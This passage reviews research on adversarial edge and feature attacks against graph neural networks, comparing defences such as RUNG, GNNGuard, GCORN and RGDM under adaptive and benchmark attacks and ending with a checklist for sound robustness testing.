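Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences and studied seven popular ones more closely. The seven covered three strategies: cleaning the graph, changing the GNN's architecture and changing its training. For each defence, they designed attacks that took its mechanism into account.

Measured robustness was about 40% lower under these adaptive attacks than under non-adaptive ones. Most of the defences were no better, or only marginally better, than an undefended GNN. The earlier favourable results therefore came largely from testing against attackers who did not know about the defence.

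Mujkanovic and colleagues also released the altered graphs from their attacks as a minimum test for new defences.

### Adaptive edge attacks on Cora ML

Hou and colleagues used adaptive PGD to test RUNG, the GNN that cuts links between very different nodes. They trained on 10% of the nodes and averaged the results over five random splits. In a local attack, the attacker targets one node, and the budget is a percentage of that node's degree. At a budget of 100%, the attacker can change four links if the target has four neighbours. The table gives the percentage of targeted nodes classified correctly after evasion attacks.

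| Model | Clean | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MLP | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 81.3 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| APPNP | 84.7 | 50.0 | 27.3 | 14.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Soft Median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| RUNG with absolute penalty | 84.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 22.0 | 14.0 |
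| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

GCN-Jaccard was barely more accurate than the undefended GCN, and at the 100% budget GNNGuard did no better than APPNP, which has no filter. The Soft Median held up much better until the budget passed 100%, when its accuracy dropped from 46.7% to 8.0%, roughly where a collapse would be expected from its breakdown point.

RUNG lost only 14.7 percentage points at the 200% budget. Its advantage over the version with the absolute penalty grew from 2.6 points at the 20% budget to 55.3 points at 200%, as expected if the pulls of many false links add up under that penalty.

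In a global attack, the attacker tries to lower accuracy on the whole test set, and the budget is a percentage of all the links in the graph.

| Model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MLP | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| GCN | 85.0 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 54.2 | 48.4 |
| GNNGuard | 83.1 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| Soft Median | 85.0 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 62.8 | 58.1 |
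| RUNG | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 65.1 |

Global attacks spread their changes over many nodes, so they do less damage to each one. RUNG's lead is also smaller against these attacks, and at a budget of 10% it was practically level with the Soft Median.

Hou and colleagues also transferred attacks between the models, computing them on each GNN in turn. All were weaker than the adaptive attack, but those computed on a separately trained copy of RUNG were only slightly weaker. Hiding a model's exact weights therefore gives little protection if the attacker knows its design.

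The experiment has two limitations. Hou and colleagues chose the RUNG settings that gave the best robustness without reducing clean accuracy by more than about one point, but a defender who does not know the attack can't choose settings this way. They also left ElasticGNN out of the adaptive comparison because it was unclear how to attack it adaptively. They tested it only on graphs altered by attacks on other models, so the evidence for its robustness is weaker.

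### When ignoring the graph works better

Edge attacks cannot affect the MLP. In the local attack, from the 50% budget onwards, it matched or beat every defended GNN except RUNG, and from 100% it was slightly ahead of RUNG as well. The difference between the two is small compared with their standard deviations, which at the 100% budget were 10.6 points for RUNG and 6.4 for the MLP.

A defence that does worse than an MLP under attack has made the graph a liability for the attacked nodes. But most nodes may not be under attack, and the GNN is more accurate on those. If a share $q$ of the nodes faces a local attack and the rest are unaffected, the GNN is the better choice overall as long as

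$$q < \frac{a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{MLP}}}{a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{attacked}}},$$

where each $a$ is an accuracy. At the 100% budget, this limit is 13% for the GCN, 15% for GNNGuard, 22% for the Soft Median and 86% for RUNG. The graph is therefore worth using with RUNG unless almost all nodes are under attack, while GNNGuard hardly extends the range in which a GCN is worthwhile. For a fraud detector, the average may be the wrong criterion, because the few attacked accounts may be the ones that matter most.

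RUNG's accuracy under heavy attack levels off close to the MLP's. This is consistent with RUNG working mainly by cutting most of the links around an attacked node and relying on the node's own features. The MLP also does better here than it would with scarce labels, because 10% of Cora ML is about 281 labelled papers, twice as many as in the usual Cora test.

### A benchmark with less informed attackers

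GNNGuard looks much better in the benchmark that Ngo and colleagues published in May 2026. The benchmark includes over 453,000 experiments, and its attackers usually rely on a fixed stand-in model, regardless of which model they are attacking.

Ngo and colleagues used five random splits and trained each model three times per split. They tuned both the tested models and the stand-ins on clean validation data. For every trained model, they selected 50 targets that it classified correctly: ten each with the highest degree, the lowest degree, the most confident predictions and the least confident predictions, plus ten at random. The attacks changed one to five links at a time.

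The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified after a single changed link, for whichever of the seven attacks did most damage.

| Dataset | GCN, evasion | GNNGuard, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, poisoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 32.1 | 8.4 | 33.5 | 10.3 |
| Citeseer | 34.5 | 4.7 | 36.4 | 6.0 |
| PubMed | 35.9 | 6.5 | 35.6 | 6.5 |

GNNGuard was the best of the tested defences on the three citation networks.

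One of the seven attacks, L¹D-RND, is a simple baseline that chooses links by the degree and features of the nodes, without using gradients or a stand-in model. It was the weakest attack against undefended GNNs on the citation networks, but against defended ones it did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. When attacks optimised on the wrong model do no better than a simple rule, resisting them is weak evidence that a defence works.

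The benchmark's results also depended on how the test was set up. Undefended GNNs misclassified only 5% to 28% of high-degree targets after poisoning, a much lower rate than for targets with few links. The usual method of selecting 40 targets, introduced with Nettack, ignores degree, so it can miss this difference. Tuning the attacked model also changed the results. For one attack on GIN, misclassification rates for the tuned and fixed versions differed by about 15 percentage points on average. On Cora and Citeseer, the tuned models were generally more vulnerable.

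### Why the two pictures differ

The budgets explain part of the disagreement. One link is 25% of the degree of a paper with four neighbours but 2% for a paper with 50. A fifth of the benchmark's targets are the nodes with the highest degrees, for which one link is a very small change. Hou and colleagues increased the budget with the degree, so well-connected targets did not have this advantage.

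Comparing the adaptive test with the benchmark gives a rough idea of how much the attacker's knowledge matters. At the 20% budget, which is one link for a node of degree five, adaptive attacks reduced the GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 40.7%, a loss of 51% of its correct predictions. GNNGuard lost 47%. In the benchmark, under the strongest single-link evasion attack on Cora, the GCN lost 32% of its correct predictions and GNNGuard lost 8%. The GCN's loss was therefore 1.6 times as large in the adaptive test as in the benchmark, while GNNGuard's was almost six times as large. Differences in datasets, budgets and targets affect both models, so most of GNNGuard's additional loss probably comes from the attacker's knowledge of its filter.

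The ranking of defences can also reverse when the attacker knows the defence. In the benchmark's single-link evasion test on Cora, GNNGuard misclassified fewer than half as many targets as RUNG on average. Under the adaptive attack with a 20% budget, RUNG was 31 percentage points more accurate than GNNGuard.

One result in the benchmark seems to contradict this explanation. Ngo and colleagues also ran an adaptive version of the PR-BCD attack directly on the defended models, and its results differed only marginally from those of the version with a stand-in. This may be because a general-purpose gradient attack gets little signal through a hard filter unless someone adapts it to that filter. Ngo and colleagues state that the benchmark does not focus on attacks designed to get around a defence's core mechanism.

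The benchmark estimates the damage from an attacker who uses existing tools and does not know the defence. The adaptive test is more relevant if the defence is public, if an attacker can learn about it by trial and error, or if a single successful attack would do serious harm.

### Feature attacks and a defence without a filter

Ngo and colleagues also ran some feature attacks as a side experiment. The ranking largely matched the one for edge attacks on the citation networks, with Nettack first and FGA second.

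The AirGNN, MAGNET and GTrans papers test their methods against features corrupted by random noise, swaps or changes computed on a stand-in model. An adaptive attack would exploit each method's rule. With MAGNET's threshold of 0.1, for example, a false word escapes the mask if the autoencoder reconstructs it with a value of at least 0.9. An attacker could therefore look for words that fit the target's surroundings but favour the wrong class.

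Clipping also hides the gradient that a feature attack needs. If a node is at distance $\|D\|$ from its neighbourhood average and outside the clipping radius $r$, a small change $\delta$ in its input changes the clipped vector directly by

$$\frac{r}{\|D\|}\left(\delta-\frac{D^\top\delta}{\|D\|^2}D\right).$$

The part of a change to a node's features that points towards or away from the average has no effect, and the rest shrinks by a factor of $\|D\|/r$, where $\|D\|$ is the node's distance from the average and $r$ is the radius. For a node 13 radii from the average, at most a thirteenth of the change remains. This protects the node against changes to its own features, but it can also stop a gradient attack from finding harmful combinations of changes at several nodes.

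Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks Subject to Node Feature Attacks*, took a different approach that does not compare a node with its neighbours. Their model, GCORN, is a GCN whose weight matrices cannot greatly amplify an error. If no node's features change by more than $\epsilon$, the change in the output for node $u$ is at most

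$$\|h_u-h_u'\| \le \epsilon\,\hat w_u\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W^{(l)}\|,$$

where $\hat w_u$ adds up the normalised weights of the walks from $u$, and $L$ is the number of layers. The defender cannot easily change the walks, but can limit the weights.

GCORN does this by moving each weight matrix towards an orthonormal one, which preserves the lengths of vectors or shortens them. The simplest version repeats

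$$\hat W_{k+1}=\hat W_k\Big(I+\tfrac12\big(I-\hat W_k^\top\hat W_k\big)\Big).$$

For a matrix with the single entry 0.8, this gives 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two. The link to the theorem is loose. An orthonormal matrix has a norm of 1 when lengths are Euclidean, but the theorem's main bounds use other norms, which can be as large as 8 for an orthonormal matrix with 64 rows and columns.

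Unlike clipping, this method lets the effect of an error grow in proportion to its size, and it does not repair the features. With Gaussian noise at every node on Cora, raising the noise scale from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced GCORN's accuracy from 77.1% to 57.6% and AirGNN's from 73.5% to 53.7%.

Abbahaddou and colleagues also tested feature attacks with PGD and Nettack. They describe PGD as white-box, meaning the attacker has access to the model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

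| Dataset | GCN, PGD | AirGNN, PGD | GCORN, PGD | GCN, Nettack | AirGNN, Nettack | GCORN, Nettack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 54.1 | 68.2 | 71.1 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 68.3 |
| Citeseer | 52.3 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 55.8 | 67.5 | 77.5 |
| PubMed | 66.1 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 60.0 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| Coauthor-CS | 71.3 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 55.8 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 67.5 | 55.7 | 68.1 | 49.2 | 56.7 | 55.8 |

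GCORN was more accurate than AirGNN in nine of the ten comparisons, although several differences under Nettack are equivalent to less than one of the 40 targets. AirGNN was still more accurate than the undefended GCN in most cases. The exception was PGD on ogbn-arxiv, where it was almost 12 points less accurate. PGD is a general-purpose attack, so these results do not show how AirGNN would perform against an attack designed around its radius.

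In a test on Cora without an attack, GCORN was almost as accurate as the GCN (78.8% compared with 79.2%), but training took 4.8 seconds instead of 2.8. Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, also describes RobustCRF, which corrects the predictions of a trained GNN without changing the model. It is based on the assumption that similar inputs should receive similar predictions.

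### False links and noisy features together

Abbahaddou and colleagues also combined the two kinds of corruption. They changed 10% of the links with an attack computed on a stand-in GCN, then added random noise to the features. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Cora ML |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCN | 76.7 | 68.7 | 47.0 | 63.3 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 76.7 | 71.5 | 49.4 | 32.2 |
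| GNNGuard | 61.0 | 65.0 | 40.3 | 32.2 |
| GCORN | 79.8 | 74.2 | 53.9 | 77.4 |

When the edge attack was combined with noise, GNNGuard was less accurate than the undefended GCN on all four datasets, although it had been more accurate on all four under the same kind of attack without noise. This fits the expectation that a filter cuts noisy nodes off from the neighbours whose features could correct theirs. GCN-Jaccard was also less accurate than the undefended GCN on Cora ML, but not on the other datasets.

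Only comparisons within the table are reliable, because its noise settings are almost certainly not on the same scale as those in the separate test. The GCN reached 76.7% on Cora here with a setting of 5.0, but only 41.7% in the separate test with a setting of 1.0 and no false links. The attacker also ignored the filters. A coordinated attack could first make genuine neighbours look different and then add false links to similar nodes.

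### Adding synthetic nodes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RGDM*, tried to strengthen defences by adding data instead of removing links. Their Robust Graph Diffusion Model learns from the attacked graph and generates new labelled nodes with links to existing ones. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data step by step. It ignores links that look unreliable while learning, but the false links remain in the graph used to train the final classifier. On Citeseer, adding 785 synthetic links reduces the share of altered links from 25% to about 20.6%.

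In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the generator, its link selection and the final classifier, SG-GSR, which is itself a robust GNN. The attacker can also change the links of synthetic nodes. The stronger version of the attack replaces the discrete choice between keeping and dropping a link with a smooth approximation, so that it can compute gradients. The table compares this version with a standard poisoning attack, each with a budget of 25% of the original links.

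| Dataset | SG-GSR, standard | With RGDM, standard | SG-GSR, adaptive | With RGDM, adaptive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 77.8 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 76.9 |
| Citeseer | 72.7 | 75.3 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| Polblogs (political blogs) | 87.8 | 88.8 | 84.4 | 86.6 |
| PubMed | 87.2 | 88.6 | 84.6 | 86.3 |

The adaptive attack lowered accuracy with RGDM by only two to three points, and the model kept a lead of about two to three points over SG-GSR alone. This drop is much smaller than those Mujkanovic and colleagues found for earlier defences. It could mean that the defence is sound or that the attack was still too weak. Wang and colleagues caution that tests at a fixed budget do not establish immunity to arbitrary adaptive attacks. Their adaptive attacks also changed only links, so they do not show how well the defence works against an attacker who corrupts features.

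The same experiments show that limiting the weights does not always help against edge attacks. Under the standard attack, GCORN was 22 points more accurate than a GCN on Cora but almost five points less accurate on PubMed.

### What a sound test needs

For a defence that filters or repairs data by comparing neighbours, a convincing test should include:

1. **An attack on the complete defended model.** The attacker should know the filter and use a smooth approximation wherever a hard threshold blocks the gradient.
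2. **Several kinds of attack.** These should include a cheap random one and altered graphs that have defeated other defences. A node should count as robust only if it withstands all of them.
3. **A range of budgets.** Results should cover single links as well as budgets of 100% of a target's degree or more, where majorities can change.
4. **Targets of every degree.** Separate results for nodes with few and many links prevent one group from hiding the other.
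5. **Corruption in different places.** Feature attacks should change the target, its neighbours and both together, and some tests should combine them with false links.
6. **Suitable baselines.** These are an MLP for edge attacks, label propagation for feature attacks and a well-tuned undefended GNN for both.
7. **Settings chosen without knowledge of the attack.** Clean accuracy and the variation between random splits should appear beside the attacked results.
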